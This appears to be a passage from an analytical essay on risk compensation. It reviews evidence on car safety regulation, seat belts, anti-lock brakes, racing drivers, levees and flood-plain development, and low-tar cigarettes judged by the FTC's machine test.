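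Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, challenged how Peltzman had grouped the deaths. If motorcyclists are counted among people killed outside cars, a boom in motorcycling can look like reckless driving by motorists. When Robertson accounted for motorcycles and removed proxies he considered distorting, Peltzman's own model indicated that regulation had reduced deaths. Robertson's later study, *Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* (1981), examined 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes from 1975 to 1978 and linked the federal standards to about 37,000 fewer deaths. Regulated cars were also involved in somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists, whereas Peltzman had predicted more.

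### Seat-belt laws

Laws requiring people to wear seat belts allow a better test, because US states adopted them at different times. New York was the first, in December 1984, and by the late 1990s only New Hampshire had none. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) compared deaths per mile across all the states from 1983 to 1997. It controlled for lasting differences between states and for changes that affected the whole country, and used the laws to isolate the effect of belt use.

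They separately counted deaths among car occupants, about 35,000 a year, and among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, about 5,000 a year. A driver's belt cannot protect people outside the car, so if belts made drivers reckless, deaths in the second group should have risen.

Each extra percentage point of belt use saved about 136 lives a year. Deaths outside cars did not change significantly, but that result is imprecise. One version of the analysis estimated a slight decrease in these deaths. In another, the central estimate was about one extra death outside a car for every seven occupants saved, and the upper end of the 95% range was about four for every ten. The data are therefore much stronger evidence against a complete offset than against a modest one.

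Several earlier studies had found that deaths rose with belt use. Cohen and Einav got the same result when they did not control for lasting differences between states, probably because people are more likely to wear belts where the roads are dangerous. They also found, consistent with Peltzman's theory, that laws letting police stop drivers just for not wearing a belt were associated with about 9% more deaths among people outside cars. This association disappeared when they changed the form of the equation, and they could not explain it.

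Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced the 2003 results and extended the data to 2019, by which time another 21 states had tightened their laws. The stricter type of law reduced occupant deaths by 5% to 9%, and most estimates showed no effect on deaths outside cars. The main exception was that deaths outside cars rose when a state moved from the weaker type of law to the stricter one in three of the four estimates that gave populous states more weight.

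In their review *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, Maheshri and Winston (2026) argue that most research overstates the benefits of seat belts. Studies based on crash tests and police reports find that belts cut deaths by 40% to 60%, but they cannot show whether belts make people more likely to crash. Studies of whole states find a reduction of about 10%.

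These studies measure different things, which probably explains much of the gap. The higher figures describe how much a belt protects the person wearing it, while the lower ones describe how a state's death rate changes when some of its drivers start wearing one. If we extrapolate Cohen and Einav's 136 lives per percentage point from no belt use to universal use, occupant deaths fall by between a fifth and a third. The rest of the gap could be due to drivers taking more risks once belted, or to the most reckless drivers being the last to buckle up.

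### Anti-lock brakes and airbags

Anti-lock brakes keep the wheels from locking, so a driver can steer while braking hard and usually stop in a shorter distance. An analysis of past crashes predicted that fitting them to every car in Germany would reduce severe crashes by 10% to 15%. Researchers in Munich tested the brakes by randomly assigning taxi drivers to cars with or without them, so that cautious or reckless drivers could not choose the brakes for themselves.

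Drivers with anti-lock brakes had fewer crashes of some types and more of others, but the same number overall. *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (Science Serving Society, 1991), a chapter by the General Motors researcher Leonard Evans, reports that these drivers seemed to reduce their caution on snow and ice by more than the better brakes justified. But the extra crashes were less severe than the ones the brakes prevented. Evans concluded that the brakes reduced harm, though by less than engineers had expected.

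Winston and colleagues followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996, including 271 who switched to a car with an airbag and 270 to one with anti-lock brakes. Safety-conscious drivers were more likely to get both devices. After allowing for this, neither device had a significant effect on collisions or injuries. The researchers inferred that drivers had used the added safety to make faster trips. Mannering told Purdue News that this change in behaviour was enough to cancel the devices' "modest technological benefits".

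This evidence is weaker than it sounds, at least for injuries. The original sample had 614 accidents that damaged only property, 16 with a possible injury and 16 with an evident injury or worse. Engineers had estimated that early airbags would cut the chance of injury by 20%. Since no more than about a third of the cars had airbags, a reduction of that size would have prevented injury in roughly one of the 16 worst accidents, too small a change for any statistical method to detect. The study also had no data on how fast people drove.

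Reason's *Nanny State* (1996) describes a study by Steven Peterson and colleagues, who found more injury and collision insurance claims for airbag-equipped cars from the 1989 to 1993 model years. German insurers likewise found higher crash rates among cars with anti-lock brakes, possibly because riskier drivers had chosen them. Hoy (2023) argues that studies must separate the choice to buy a device from the way it changes people's driving, as the Munich trial's design did.

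### Racing drivers

Driver behaviour is easier to study in NASCAR, the main American stock-car racing series, than on ordinary roads, because safety equipment is compulsory and skilled drivers return to the same tracks in similar cars. *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (Sobel and Nesbit, 2007) used race and accident records from 1972 to 1993, according to Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015). As cars became safer, accidents increased but drivers were less likely to be injured, according to The New Zealand Initiative's summary of the results in *Does society's suppression of risk actually increase risk-taking behaviour?* The additional accidents therefore offset some, but not all, of the benefit of safer cars.

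Andrew Maness's research on 662 races from 1994 to 2013 suggests how large this offset might be. Sex, Drugs and Economics (2014), an economics blog, reports his finding that recklessness rises by as much as 3.8% when driver safety improves by 10%. If that means 3.8% more crashes, each 10% less dangerous, the total danger to drivers falls by 6.6% instead of 10%, so recklessness offsets about a third of the safety improvement.

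Safety rules for drivers can also put other people at risk. Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, studied a major NASCAR safety rule and found strong evidence that it led to more accidents on the track and more danger to spectators and pit crews. Peltzman raised the same problem for pedestrians, but the NASCAR data are much better.

*Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that safety changes in Formula One between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, so drivers may have offset the entire safety benefit by changing how they drove.

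### Risk homeostasis

Risk compensation means that people offset some of a safety gain by taking more risk. In his stronger theory of risk homeostasis, the psychologist Gerald Wilde argued that drivers have a target level of risk per hour and adjust their behaviour to return to it, as a thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature. If he was right, drivers eventually offset 100% of any safety gain, and only changing their target can make them safer.

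The long-run record contradicts this. US deaths per mile were more than ten times as high in 1921 as in 1988. To keep the risk per hour constant, drivers in 1988 would have had to travel more than ten times as fast as in 1921. Evans found that deaths per unit of distance fell by 4% to 10% a year in 12 industrialised countries from the late 1960s to the late 1980s. Drivers also accept very different risks on different roads. The death rate per mile on some American rural roads was more than nine times that on urban interstates.

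Offsets can also exceed 100%, which Wilde's theory does not predict. When Sweden and Iceland switched from driving on the left to driving on the right, many people expected more accidents, but deaths fell substantially, presumably because everyone was being careful. Wilde's defenders can still say that drivers keep their *feeling* of risk constant. Evans allowed that this was possible, but the claim cannot be tested with crash records, and it does not imply that safety measures fail.

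### When the offset is large

There is no usual size for the offset, even among road users.

| Safety improvement | Estimated offset | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Seat-belt laws | Little or none | Cohen and Einav; Anderson and colleagues |
| Motorcycle helmet laws, judged from their repeal | Close to none | Evans |
| NASCAR safety measures, 1994–2013 | Up to about a third | Sex, Drugs and Economics |
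| Better acceleration when crossing traffic | About three-quarters | Evans |
| Anti-lock brakes in Munich taxis | All of the fall in crashes, less of the fall in harm | Evans |
| Formula One safety changes, 1963–1973 | All | *Estimating the Offsetting Effects* |
| Painted pedestrian crossings | More than all | Evans |

People respond most to improvements they can notice. In the acceleration experiment, drivers waited to cross in front of an approaching car. A more powerful engine gave them an extra half-second of safety margin, and they used up 0.37 seconds of it by accepting shorter gaps. Evans knew of no measurable response to changes that road users could not see, such as protective beams inside car doors.

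A seat belt is visible, but it doesn't change how the car handles, and ordinary drivers crash so rarely that they may give little thought to surviving a crash. Racing drivers have to think about it, since those in the Indianapolis 500 died at about 1,400 times the ordinary rate per mile. This may be why Formula One drivers responded especially strongly to changes in their chance of surviving a crash, while seat-belt laws had little visible effect on how motorists drove.

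*Notes on risk compensation* argues that the reward for taking more risk also matters, and that it is much greater for a racing driver than for a commuter.

Drivers have less reason to avoid driving dangerously when other people bear part of the harm. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, found that car insurance led to more road deaths in US data from 1970 to 1998. Like a safety device, insurance reduces what a driver loses in an accident, but it does not make the accident any less dangerous.

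Painted crossings had a similar effect on pedestrians. Over five years, cars hit 177 people at 400 marked crossings and 31 at 400 unmarked ones. More people used the marked crossings, but the risk was still about twice as high after adjusting for that. The paint seems to have given hollow assurance by making pedestrians feel safe without making drivers more careful.

### Slow changes and extra driving

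Some offsets may take years to appear, so a short trial would miss them. Drivers have to learn what a new device can do, and people who grow up with it may never become as cautious as those who learned without it. Comparing states over a longer period helps only if driving habits change faster in the states that change their laws. If seat belts gradually made drivers across the whole country less careful, controlling for nationwide trends would remove that effect from the estimate.

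Some evidence suggests that riskier driving does not gradually offset the benefits of belt laws. Anderson and colleagues found that four or more years after a state began strict enforcement, occupant deaths were still about 8% lower, and deaths outside cars had not risen. In one version of the analysis, the benefit grew over time.

A bigger gap is that most of this research measures how people drive and provides little evidence on how much they drive. The seat-belt studies use deaths per mile, a rate that does not rise just because people drive more. NASCAR records cannot show whether safer cars lead more people to take up racing. Winston and colleagues counted accidents per driver each year, which would capture extra trips by existing drivers but not an increase in the number of drivers. Maheshri and Winston point out that a driver who feels safer in a belt may be more willing to make a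 trip in a snowstorm.

If belt laws cut deaths per mile by 8%, an 8.7% rise in driving would return total deaths to their original level. From 1983 to 1997, US road deaths per mile fell but total deaths stayed roughly constant, because Americans drove more. They had many reasons to drive more, and none of these studies estimates how much of the increase came from feeling safer.

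## Levees and building on flood plains

Growth in exposure is easier to measure on flood plains than on roads, because houses don't move, and census records and maps show roughly when they were built. A levee is an embankment that keeps a river or the sea off low-lying land. It makes each house behind it safer, but it can also lead people to build so many more houses there that a flood does more damage when water eventually gets through.

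The geographer Gilbert White criticised America's heavy reliance on flood-control structures in his 1945 thesis. *Sociohydrology*, a review of research on people and water, credits him with first identifying the problem, which researchers often call the levee effect. Burby (2006), in *Hurricane Katrina and the Paradoxes of Government Disaster Policy*, called it the "safe development paradox" and argued that the federal government had substantially increased the potential for catastrophic losses by trying to make hazardous areas safer.

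### From frequent small floods to rare large ones

A levee keeps out the floods that used to come every few years, so buyers pay more for the land behind it and developers build there. Without regular floods to remind them of the risk, some residents stop preparing. When water later rises above the levee or part of the levee collapses, the flood reaches far more property than it would have before. The city often responds by building a higher levee, which can attract still more development.

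Suppose 1,000 houses stand on a flood plain. Each year there is a 10% chance of a small flood that does $20,000 of damage to every house, and a 1% chance of a large flood that does $200,000 of damage to every house. The expected damage is $4,000 per house per year, half from each kind of flood. A levee that stops only the small floods halves this, so the break-even growth in the number of houses is 100%.

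| Houses | Expected damage per year | Damage in a large flood |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000, no levee | $4 million | $200 million |
| 1,000, with levee | $2 million | $200 million |
| 1,500, with levee | $3 million | $300 million |
| 2,000, with levee | $4 million | $400 million |
| 3,000, with levee | $6 million | $600 million |

With 1,500 houses, average damage is a quarter lower than before the levee, but a large flood does 50% more damage. A levee can therefore reduce average damage and still make the worst year much worse. Car crashes are different because they mostly happen one at a time, whereas a failed levee can flood every house behind it at once.

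*Reconstruction of New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina* (Kates, Colten and colleagues, 2007) describes this as a general pattern. Getting better at coping with hazards that strike at least once a century can leave societies more vulnerable to rarer ones. For example, when firefighters quickly put out forest fires, fuel builds up for the fire that escapes them.

### Accreditation and flood insurance

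In the United States, official approval of a levee changes the rules for building and insurance behind it. The usual standard is the "100-year flood", which has a 1% chance of occurring in any year. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) maps the land that such a flood would cover. Owners there with federally backed mortgages must buy flood insurance, and new buildings must generally stand above the expected water level.

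A town or levee owner can ask FEMA to accredit a levee. Once engineers confirm that the levee meets FEMA's criteria, FEMA redraws its flood map to take the protected land out of the high-risk zone. Premiums fall and flood insurance becomes optional. Environmental Defense's *Katrina's Costly Wake* (2006), a report by four campaign groups, objects that people can then build at ground level without insurance, and that escaping the insurance rules has become a main goal of many flood-control projects.

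A 100-year flood is more likely than it sounds. The chance of at least one during a 30-year mortgage is

1 − 0.99^30 ≈ 26%.

Over a century, a levee built exactly to the standard has about a 63% chance of meeting a flood too big for it, and it may also fail in a smaller flood if it has a fault.

*Levees* (Vinnakota and Ziff, 2023) tested how levees affect flood insurance by comparing places that had just gained a levee with places that would gain one at least four years later. Before construction, about 8% of homes had flood insurance. Over the next three years, the new levees reduced this share by 1.6 percentage points, or a fifth. People evidently dropped their insurance before the levees were accredited. Accreditation caused no further significant change, perhaps because it makes insurance cheaper as well as optional. But the test that separated accreditation from construction covered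 only 40 levees, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

The official line may also influence where people build. According to *The safe development paradox of the United States regulatory floodplain*, 24% of developed US land lies outside the 100-year flood plain but within 250 metres of its edge. This could mean people treat the line as the limit of the danger, although many towns grew up near rivers long before anyone drew it.

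### How much building levees cause

Georgic and Klaiber (2022) estimated in *A Flood of Construction* that new levees raised the rate of home building by more than 50% compared with areas without levees. The effect lasted for decades but gradually weakened. The total number of houses increases by a smaller percentage than the rate of building. For example, if an area's housing grows by 3% a year instead of 2%, it has 22% more houses after 20 years than it otherwise would. A levee that halved the expected damage per house would still reduce the area's total expected damage by 39%, though a large flood would hit 22% more houses.

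In *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, Ding, Lin and colleagues combined about 70 years of land-use maps with records of thousands of levees. After levees were built, urban growth sped up more on the protected flood plains than in the surrounding counties. In some counties growth slowed instead, and the national effect seems to have reversed over time, which they attribute to better regulation. Their method shows an association and cannot rule out that governments built levees where they expected growth.

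*Time Consistent Infrastructure Investments* (Ouazad and Kahn, 2025) follows neighbourhoods from 1940 to 2010 to study levees the federal government built after the Flood Control Act of 1936. By 1960, house values behind the levees had risen about 15% relative to other neighbourhoods in the same county, and the relative gain was still about 9% in later decades. Part of the gain was catching up, because houses in these areas had been cheaper.

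Ouazad and Kahn found mixed results for population. In their comparison of whole counties, protected neighbourhoods gained people and homes for about four decades, but by 2000 and 2010 they had fewer of both than the comparison predicted. Among neighbourhoods close to the edge of a protected area, those on the protected side became denser. Ouazad and Kahn argue that physical flood risk changes gradually across that edge while the official label changes abruptly, so a sudden difference there suggests that people respond to the label.

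More recent levees have had smaller effects on prices. *Private Benefits from Public Investment in Climate Adaptation and Resilience* (Bradt and Aldy, 2023) examined repeat sales of homes around 80 levees that the US Army Corps of Engineers had built since 1990. Protected homes gained 2.8% in value. Unprotected homes near the water lost up to 1.1%, because a levee can push floodwater towards them. The gains came to $862 million and the losses to $631 million, so most of the protected owners' gain came at other people's expense. Most of the levees with known costs were worth less to homeowners than they cost to build.

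There is less evidence on damage than on development. UC Davis' *Behind the Levee* summarises a Mississippi study that found levees prevented $51 million of flood damage a year in one district but increased the risk for a third of the homes behind them. Auerswald, Moyle and colleagues (2019) call the levee effect "well-documented" in *Socio-economic and ecological trade-offs of flood management*. However, *The Safe Development Paradox in Flood Risk Management*, a review of research since 2000, found that case studies cover few parts of the world and mostly concern river floods.

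In the 1960s, engineers in Bangladesh built a levee along only one bank of the Jamuna River, which allows an unusually direct comparison of protected and unprotected land. In *The interplay between structural flood protection, population density, and flood mortality*, Ferdous, Di Baldassarre and colleagues (2020) found that a protected district gained 22 people per square kilometre each year, while an unprotected district across the river gained 10. The 2017 floods covered a similar share of a protected rural area and an unprotected one, but the death rate was 3 per 100,000 in the protected area and 1 per 100,000 in the other. Ferdous and colleagues suggest that the levee made people complacent.

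The death rates are weak evidence for this because they are based on very few deaths, roughly three among about 111,000 people in the protected area and one or two among about 146,000 in the unprotected one. Ferdous and colleagues advise caution. They also report that the protected areas suffered less damage from ordinary floods and had more economic growth.

### New Orleans and Hurricane Katrina

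River floods and hurricanes caused 27 major disasters in New Orleans in its first 288 years, about one every 11 years. As Kates and colleagues recount, residents rebuilt each time, often expanded the city, and designed new levees to withstand a storm like the most recent one.

Hurricane Betsy destroyed 27,000 houses in 1965. *Lake Pontchartrain and Vicinity Hurricane Protection Project* (Mittal, 2005) reports that Congress authorised new levees and floodwalls that year, designed for a hurricane expected once in 200 to 300 years. The project doubled the protected area, and planners counted the value of future development there among its benefits. In New Orleans East, the Army Corps of Engineers extended levees into empty wetlands. In 1978 a local congressman, Bob Livingston, asked whether protecting only the places where people already lived would have been far cheaper. Developers later filled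 the wetlands with houses, and most of the buildings in New Orleans East when Katrina arrived were built after Betsy.

The levees may have changed where people lived more than how many lived there. According to Brookings (2025), New Orleans's population fell by 23% between 1960 and 2000, while development spread into low-lying land to the east and north and vacancy soared in the historic neighbourhoods. The Corps had expected the wider metropolitan area to grow with or without new protection. Its *Interim Survey Report, Lake Pontchartrain, Louisiana and Vicinity* (1962) predicted continued rapid development despite severe hurricane damage. In *Lake Pontchartrain, La., and Vicinity* (1983), a budget document, the Corps saw little evidence that protection was attracting or intensifying development, mainly because there was hardly any safer land nearby. That may be true of the region, but it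 seems unlikely in New Orleans East, where the levees and drainage made building possible.

Katrina struck on 29 August 2005. Floodwalls along three canals failed within hours, and water covered about 80% of New Orleans, up to five metres deep in places. The hurricane and flooding damaged more than 134,000 homes, about 70% of the city's occupied housing. Kates and colleagues put the death toll at about 1,570 in Louisiana, mostly New Orleans residents, and the city's financial losses at $40 billion to $50 billion. New building accounts for only part of these totals, because the flood also hit neighbourhoods much older than the levees of the 1960s.

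When Katrina hit, the levee system was only 60% to 90% complete, depending on the area, but the canal floodwalls that gave way were finished. Environmental Defense cites engineers who concluded that weak soil under the levees caused at least three of the failures, while the water was still several feet below the top of the walls. The Corps had also received data in 1972 showing that the levees needed to be higher, but did not use it. People had settled behind walls that could not hold the water they were built to hold, so their risk was higher than the official odds implied, even without a storm larger than the walls were designed for.

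The Corps now plans to keep the rebuilt system at the 100-year standard, which is nominally lower than the 1965 standard. The Waterways Journal's *Corps Releases General Re-evaluation Reports For NOLA-Area Levee Lifts* reports that the region needs this level of protection to qualify for federal flood insurance. The Corps recommends raising 50 miles of levee around Lake Pontchartrain over more than 50 years, at a cost of $1.1 billion.

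### When building behind a levee is worthwhile

Economists reply that a city can sensibly build on protected land even if it will flood one day. Riverside land may be close to jobs and ports, and the alternatives may be expensive or far away. In the earlier example, the remaining risk behind the levee costs each house $2,000 a year on average. If living there is worth $5,000 a year more to a family than living in the best place on dry land, the family comes out $3,000 a year ahead. If it is worth only $1,000 more, the family would be better off elsewhere but may still choose the flood plain if it overlooks the risk or expects taxpayers to cover the loss.

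The argument therefore depends on residents knowing the remaining risk and paying for it, and many do neither. Ferdous and colleagues cite research which found that people behind a 200-year levee in California's Sacramento–San Joaquin Delta ignored the risk or greatly underestimated it. Insurance coverage also falls after levees are built, which leaves more of the cost to disaster aid. Since 2021, FEMA has priced policies to reflect more of the risk that remains behind levees, and insurers could apply the same principle to AI. But this pricing has little effect on people who don't buy a policy.

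A levee is most justified where a dense town already exists and cannot easily move. Scientific American's *Levees and the illusion of Flood Control* cites Winona, Minnesota, a town of 25,000 people between the Mississippi and 500-foot bluffs. Its levee prevented flood damage in 10 of its first 26 years and should eventually repay its cost. By contrast, Nicholas Pinter, who led the UC Davis study, criticised the levees around Natomas in Sacramento as a way to encourage billions of dollars of construction, and said in CapRadio's *Scientists say levees can increase flood risk and long term damage* (2016) that the profits went to developers.

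Ouazad and Kahn reached a similar conclusion with a model of St Louis, in which the best levees protected dense areas near the centre without encouraging sprawl. They also examined a problem that the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described in 1977. A government may prefer that nobody build on a flood plain, but people build there because they expect that it will be worth protecting them once they have. In the model, a government that could not commit to a long-term plan built a much larger levee system, and three to four times as many people moved onto the flood plain. A government that could commit still built levees but let them gradually deteriorate, because promising to maintain them would have attracted more people.

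## Low-tar cigarettes and official test numbers

Low-tar cigarettes probably gave smokers no protection, unlike levees, which keep out small floods even when building behind them makes large floods more damaging. Yet for four decades American smokers could compare brands using tar figures from a government-approved test, and many switched to brands with lower figures for their health.

### How the machine smoked

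Tar is the particles in cigarette smoke, excluding nicotine and water. After studies in the 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer, cigarette companies advertised low tar figures, each using its own test method. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices US advertising, persuaded them to stop in 1960. It reversed course in 1966, the year the Public Health Service declared that less tar and nicotine very probably meant less harm. Peeler's *Cigarette Testing and the Federal Trade Commission* recounts that the FTC allowed companies to advertise tar and nicotine figures if the figures came from a standard test and appeared without health claims. The FTC's laboratory was ready to test cigarettes by mid-1967. In 1970, the FTC proposed making the figures compulsory in advertisements, but it shelved the rule after the main companies agreed among themselves to print them.

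The test machine took a two-second puff of 35 ml once a minute until the cigarette had burned down to a set length. Tobacco researchers had picked the puff settings arbitrarily in the 1930s, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Risks Associated with Smoking Cigarettes with Low Machine-Measured Yields of Tar* (2001). The FTC wanted only to compare brands under identical conditions and never thought the machine imitated a person. "No two human smokers smoke in the same way," it wrote in 1967.

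By this measure, the tar yield of the average cigarette sold fell from 37 mg in 1954 to 21.6 mg in 1968 and 12 mg in 1997. If smokers had really inhaled 44% less tar per cigarette in 1997 than in 1968, and their risk had fallen in proportion, smoking would have had to grow by 80% to cancel the benefit.

### Why people inhaled more than the machine did

Most people smoke for nicotine, and when a cigarette gives them less of it they smoke harder, which is called compensatory smoking. Because smoke contains tar and nicotine in a fairly fixed ratio, smokers who keep up their nicotine intake also take in about as much tar as before. Across 32 studies, smokers took an average puff of 43 ml every 34 seconds, about twice as much smoke per minute as the official testing machine drew.

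The main innovation behind low-tar cigarettes made this easy. Manufacturers put tiny holes in the filter so that each puff drew in fresh air along with the smoke. If a share d of the puff is air, a smoker who wants as much smoke as in an undiluted 35 ml puff needs a puff of

35/(1−d) ml.

| Cigarette | Air in each puff | Puff needed |
|---|---|---|
| Marlboro | 13% | 40 ml |
| Marlboro Lights | 23% | 45 ml |
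| Virginia Slims Lights 100 | 40% | 58 ml |
| Carlton 100 | 83% | 206 ml |

A Marlboro Lights smoker could therefore make up the whole difference with a puff only slightly larger than average. A Carlton smoker would have needed 206 ml puffs, which nobody takes, but could puff more often or cover the ventilation holes, which were just millimetres from the lips and fingers. Most smokers did not know the holes existed. When researchers taped over half the holes on a cigarette rated at 4 mg of tar, the machine measured 7 mg, and with all of them covered, 12.6 mg. Covering the holes mattered much less on some brands. Marlboro Lights smokers took in as much carbon monoxide with the holes open as with their lips or fingers over them.

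Manufacturers could also lower the reading without much reducing what smokers inhaled. The machine puffed once a minute, so it took fewer puffs from a cigarette with faster-burning paper. A longer paper band around the filter made the machine stop sooner, leaving tobacco under the band that a person could still smoke.

The companies deliberately designed cigarettes that gave low readings on the machine but a full dose of nicotine to a person who puffed harder, because they had found that smokers abandoned brands that delivered less. Some of the lowest-rated brands contained 8.7 to 11.2 mg of nicotine in their tobacco, compared with an average of 10.2 mg for American brands. An internal industry study in 1975 found that smokers got the same tar and nicotine from light cigarettes as from regular ones. Company files also describe filters and chemical treatments that might have removed specific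 poisons from smoke. The National Cancer Institute notes that no company could advertise such a cigarette as safer without admitting that its other brands were dangerous, and the industry denied that they were.

Brown & Williamson challenged the test in court when the FTC sued it over advertising for its Barclay cigarette. Barclay had an official rating of 1 mg of tar in 1981, but smokers' lips closed air channels that stayed open in the testing machine. The FTC estimated the true rating at 3 to 7 mg and withdrew the official one, but the company kept advertising 1 mg. In court, the company argued that smokers compensated on every brand and that the whole system was therefore deceptive. The court replied that the test only compared the tar a person would get from two cigarettes smoked the same way, and that nobody had a better method.

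That was a fair description of the test, but people did not smoke light cigarettes the same way as regular ones. The tar figures were accurate and reproducible, and a government agency backed them, which made them more persuasive than the companies' own claims had been. An accurate measurement of the wrong thing can give false assurance, as when an AI safety score mostly tracks capability.

### Whether the risk fell

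For a time, the medical evidence supported low-tar cigarettes. Studies from the late 1960s and 1970s found less lung cancer among people who smoked filtered or lower-tar brands, and later studies found the same in several populations. The Surgeon General's 1981 report suggested that falling tar levels might already have reduced lung cancer deaths. This is one reason the FTC kept its test through the 1980s.

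National lung cancer death rates among white men did not peak until 1990, and rates among women were still rising in 2001, although women were more likely to smoke low-tar brands. Changes in how many people smoked were enough to explain these trends without any benefit from new cigarette designs. The American Cancer Society also ran two very large studies of smokers, from 1959 to 1965 and from 1982 to 1988. Smokers in the second study used cigarettes with far lower tar ratings but had a higher risk of lung cancer, even after researchers adjusted for how many cigarettes they smoked a day and how many years they had smoked.

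Two biases could explain why low-tar cigarettes looked better in the earlier studies. People who choose low-tar brands tend to worry about their health, so they may be more likely to cut down or quit later. If researchers don't check for this, they will attribute the benefit to the cigarette. Many studies also compared people who smoked the same number of cigarettes a day. If someone switches to a light brand and goes from 20 a day to 25, that method compares them with other 25-a-day smokers and misses the harm of the extra five.

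The National Cancer Institute concluded in 2001 that fifty years of changes in cigarette design had not benefited public health. It also said that anyone claiming a new cigarette is safer should have to prove it, because smokers will seize on such a promise. A 2004 study, summarised in the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Tips from Other Journals*, found identical lung cancer risks for low-tar and medium-tar brands and a higher risk for unfiltered high-tar ones. Switching from unfiltered to filtered cigarettes may therefore have helped somewhat, but switching from regular filtered cigarettes to light ones did not.

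Light cigarettes may even have been more harmful. The U.S. Surgeon General's 2014 report has a section headed "Low-Tar Cigarettes Do Not Reduce Risk of Lung Cancer". Smokers' risk of lung cancer doubled for men and increased tenfold for women over roughly half a century, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *New Surgeon General's Report Shows*. The Surgeon General's report attributed the increase in one type of lung cancer, adenocarcinoma, to changes in the design and composition of cigarettes since the 1950s. It could not establish which changes were responsible, and found only suggestive evidence that ventilated filters and a group of carcinogens called nitrosamines contributed.

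### Market share and quitting

Cigarettes rated at 15 mg of tar or less had 2% of the US market in 1967, 56% in 1981 and 87% in 2000, according to the Federal Trade Commission's *Cigarette Report for 2013* (2016). Total cigarette sales rose by 21% from 1967 to their peak in 1981, then fell by 35% by 2000.

The official test only partly explains the popularity of light brands. *Illusion of filtration* reports that filtered cigarettes rose from 1.4% of sales in 1952 to over 40% by the end of that decade, so demand for reassurance was already strong before the FTC tested anything. The companies also promoted low-tar brands heavily. For many years these brands' share of advertising spending was larger than their share of sales, according to an earlier monograph from the National Cancer Institute. Few smokers saw the test numbers on the pack, since brands that printed them made up just 6% of the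 market in 1994. Most packs instead carried a term such as "Light", which companies used for cigarettes that measured roughly 7 to 15 mg of tar, or "Ultra-Light", which they used for those that measured less. The FTC had never defined either term.

Light brands could become more popular without more people smoking. They raised total harm only if they kept people smoking who would otherwise have quit, or attracted people who would never have started. Companies marketed light brands to smokers who were thinking of quitting, but studies disagree about whether this kept them smoking.

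*Cessation among smokers of "light" cigarettes* (Tindle, Rigotti and colleagues, 2006) used a national survey from 2000. CBS News reported that over a third of the more than 12,000 current and former smokers surveyed had used light cigarettes to reduce their health risks, and that Tindle concluded that doing so significantly reduced their chances of quitting. But a survey taken at one time cannot easily separate cause from effect, because people who struggled to quit for decades had more time to try a light brand than people who quit early.

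In a 2003 survey of 30,800 people who had smoked during the previous year, 38% had at some point switched to a lighter cigarette. Switchers were more likely to have tried to quit in the past year (51% versus 41%), but among those who tried, only 9% of switchers had recently succeeded, compared with 17% of the others. Overall, 4.3% of switchers and 7.0% of other smokers had quit. The gap was widest among people who had switched partly as a way of quitting, while people who had switched only to reduce the harm quit as often as anyone else. If false reassurance were the main cause of the gap, that last group should have been the least likely to quit. Light cigarettes may have been a bad method of quitting, or a method that the most addicted people tended to choose.

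Another study followed the same smokers over time, which makes it better suited to the question. Between 1989 and 1991, 19% of regular smokers and 8% of light smokers moved to a lower tar category. By 1993, those who had switched were neither more nor less likely than other smokers to have tried to quit or to have succeeded, although they had wanted to quit more. Myers (2003), in *Study Finds Smokers of Low-Tar Cigarettes More Motivated to Quit*, a statement for the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, took this as a sign that low-tar brands had weakened the motivation of the smokers who most wanted to quit. That is possible, but wanting to quit does not reliably lead to quitting, so the switch may also have had no effect. *Misperceptions of "light" cigarettes abound* found a similar pattern in New Zealand, where smokers of light brands were more likely to plan to quit and more confident that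 they could, but not significantly more likely to have tried.

Because a light cigarette that was no safer had a break-even growth of zero, even a small reduction in quitting would have raised total harm. If light cigarettes caused the whole gap in the 2003 survey, and the gap persisted with nobody relapsing, 64% of switchers would still be smoking after ten years, compared with 48% of the others. If the study that followed smokers over time is right, there would be no difference, and light cigarettes would have raised total harm only by attracting new smokers or by being more dangerous. None of these studies measured how many people took up smoking because light brands existed.

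### Withdrawing the number

The FTC took 14 years to withdraw its support for the test. It asked for a scientific conference in 1994 and proposed changes in 1997, but the companies wanted to keep the test as it was, and health agencies asked for time to review the science. The 2001 monograph was part of that review. In November 2008 the FTC cancelled its 1966 guidance and told companies to stop implying that it endorsed the figures.

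The FTC's notice in the Federal Register (2008) summarises 36 public comments, of which 27 supported the decision and seven opposed it. All four major manufacturers opposed it. They wanted to wait for a better test, and Philip Morris warned that companies would go back to advertising figures from competing methods. Some suggested a disclaimer such as "results may vary". The FTC answered that no replacement was in sight and that its apparent endorsement of the numbers undermined its advice to smokers not to trust them. Companies could still publish tar figures as long as they didn't mislead anyone, though by then none of the major manufacturers printed them on packs.

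The FTC took no action on the word "light", partly because a federal judge had already banned it in a racketeering case that was under appeal. Congress then banned such labels in the Tobacco Control Act of 2009, after other countries had done so.

Removing words such as "light" from cigarette packs did not fully correct smokers' beliefs. In Thailand, which removed the words in 2007, fewer smokers afterwards thought light cigarettes were less harmful, and *Socioeconomic Differences in the Effectiveness of the Removal of the "Light" Descriptor* found the steepest decline among people with less money and education. But *What do we know about the effects of exposure to 'Low alcohol'*, a systematic review of product labels, found two studies that surveyed smokers before and after national bans, and in one of them the false beliefs later returned to their old level. The way the cigarettes feel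 may help explain why. *The importance of the belief that "light" cigarettes are smoother* found that, among smokers in South Korea, believing light cigarettes felt smoother on the throat and chest was by far the best predictor of believing they were less harmful. The smoke still feels mild after a ban on the words because the cigarettes keep their ventilation holes.

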